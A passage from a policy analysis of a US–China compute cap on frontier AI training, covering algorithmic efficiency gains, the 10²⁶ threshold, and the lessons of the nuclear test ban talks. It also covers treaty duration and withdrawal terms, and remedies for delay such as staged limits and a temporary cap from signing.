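The five-year figures are a long extrapolation, and even the two-year figures may be too high. At the slower rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a threefold gain each year, the compute allowed under the cap would be nine times as effective after two years. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, one technique makes a small run only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A small hidden cluster might therefore benefit less than the table suggests. A cap could also slow the search for improvements, since nobody could test them in larger runs.

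Even at the start, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most had used less compute than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these advanced the state of the art, and some used considerably less than 10²⁶, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss fairly capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead since June. That threshold would determine which developers face regulation, whereas a cap would determine which training runs are illegal, but a cap of 10²⁶ could miss the same models.

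On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more computing power. He suggested that if one of them had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, matching it with newer methods would still take about 10²⁶. This is a guess, but if he is right, a cap of 10²⁶ could still restrain the very strongest models for a while, even if it allowed most of the others.

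Governments could limit results instead of operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Better algorithms reduce loss, so they would not make such a limit outdated as they would a limit on operations. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on loss would also be harder to check than a limit on chips, because inspectors would need to test the model itself. China would probably find that more intrusive than a chip count.

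### What delay does to a deal

A two-year delay did limited damage to the test ban. China finished its tests, but a ban on nuclear explosions prohibited the same thing in 1996 as it would have in 1994. A fixed compute cap, by contrast, would lose some of its effect every month. If a given amount of computing power becomes six times as effective each year, it becomes about 16 per cent more effective each month and about a hundred times as effective over 31 months, the length of the Geneva talks.

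The United States stopped nuclear tests on its own while it waited for China, but it could not easily do the same with AI development. In Gan's scenario, a leader that halts alone loses its lead after 12 months, well before talks as long as those in Geneva would finish. The United States could slow down instead. In the model, a leader that devoted even 0.86 per cent of its computing power to research on stronger AI would stay narrowly ahead, but it would have almost no time to respond to a surprise.

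Both countries would also have a reason to train as much as possible before the cap began. China and France carried out their last tests shortly before the test ban opened for signature. AI developers could do the same with training runs, on a larger scale, and keep the resulting models.

Waiting would give engineers time to develop better ways of checking what chips are doing, and it might make China more willing to sign. But the checks would have to improve quickly, because they would need to detect ever smaller clusters.

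### How long a cap should last

Negotiators would also have to decide how the agreement ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes terms for a compute limit signed by China and the members of NATO:

- The agreement lasts five years. During that time a new organisation proposes the conditions under which governments may raise the limit.
- The conditions must deal with AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society.
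- If the members cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement for two more or let it end.
- A member may withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

The conditions for ending the limit would be difficult to write. An expert council could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept its view of the risks. A period without serious AI incidents would be easier to verify, though someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. None of the treaties Finke surveys lists specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly set rules for members that want to leave early.

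Arms control treaties vary widely in their duration and withdrawal terms. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was to last 15 years and required six months' notice of withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice but no reason. Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement built one that quickly, the members would need to be free to respond.

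Five years is a very long time to keep a compute cap fixed, though it is short for a treaty. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the same amount of compute could do almost 7,800 times as much by the end. Finke expects algorithms to keep improving under the cap, yet the proposal focuses on when to raise the limit. Governments that wanted to hold AI at a certain level would also need a way to lower it.

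China might like the five-year review because it could let the agreement lapse if it had fallen further behind. In the Geneva test ban talks, it insisted on a clause that let it reopen the question of peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States would also be able to let the cap lapse. If either country expected the cap to end, it could use the last year to prepare for a new race.

The withdrawal clause would mainly help governments that left openly. Two years into Gan's pause, a follower that gave four months' notice and then started training would need about nine months to catch up, including the notice period. If it cheated, it would need less than six months and the leader would have no warning, so notice periods cannot replace monitoring.

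### Remedies for delay

The remedies below would make it harder for either country to gain by delaying. Each would cost both sides something.

| Remedy | Drawback for China | Drawback for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Staged limits: the ceiling falls every year as algorithms improve | Inspections spread to smaller sites, and China may never train at the scale its rival once used | Companies lose the use of large clusters they have already paid for |
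| Equal ceilings: the same limit applies to every country's training runs | The United States keeps more chips for experiments and customers | It gives up its advantage in scale, and China can catch up |
| A fixed start date | China must stop even if its developers are still behind | China can use the time to catch up, and the checks may not be ready |
| A ban on a last rush: a temporary limit applies from the day of signing | China cannot use the waiting period as it did before 1996 | American companies stop before inspectors can confirm that Chinese ones have |
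| Entry into force without a single-state veto | Other rivals may stay outside | Chinese companies might train models in countries outside the agreement |

Lowering the cap in stages would deal most directly with better algorithms. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. But the two governments would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and developers usually keep the relevant figures secret. Fixing the schedule in advance would avoid a yearly dispute, but the assumed rate of improvement could be wrong.

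A fixed start date for the cap would invite a rush of large training runs beforehand, unless the date came soon after signing or a temporary limit covered the gap. Whether China accepted a temporary limit would depend on its level. If each country could train only up to its own previous record, the limit would hold China behind the United States. If both could train up to the largest run that either had completed, China could still catch up, and the United States would gain nothing from a final burst of training. The second version resembles the equal treatment that China asked for in Geneva. However, it would require American companies to disclose their largest runs, and China might spend the interim period on the rush of training that the limit was meant to discourage.

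Governments could instead limit how companies divide their computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share it spends on making models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also favours restricting research computing, and uses a formula in which software progress rises with research computing to the power of 0.45. This formula implies that the cut in Dean and Larsen's example would reduce progress by about 42 per cent if the amount of research labour stayed the same. The limit would slow work on better algorithms as well as larger runs, and companies could keep serving customers. But inspectors would need detailed records of what each chip was doing. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent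 even if companies tried to cheat. China and the United States would both have to open far more of their data centres' work to outsiders than a chip count requires.

The agreement could enter into force once the United States and China had ratified it, with other countries joining later, so that no other country could block it. No rule on entry into force can remove those two countries' vetoes, because a cap without either of them would achieve little. To stop either from signing and then waiting for the other to ratify, both could apply the cap for 18 months from the day of signing, after which it would lapse unless both had ratified.

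That deadline would put pressure on both Beijing and the US Senate, which rejected the test ban. If the Senate rejected the compute cap too, both countries would resume competing with more chips and better algorithms than they had when they signed. China would also have to either admit inspectors before it knew whether the United States would ratify or accept 18 months in which neither side could check the other.
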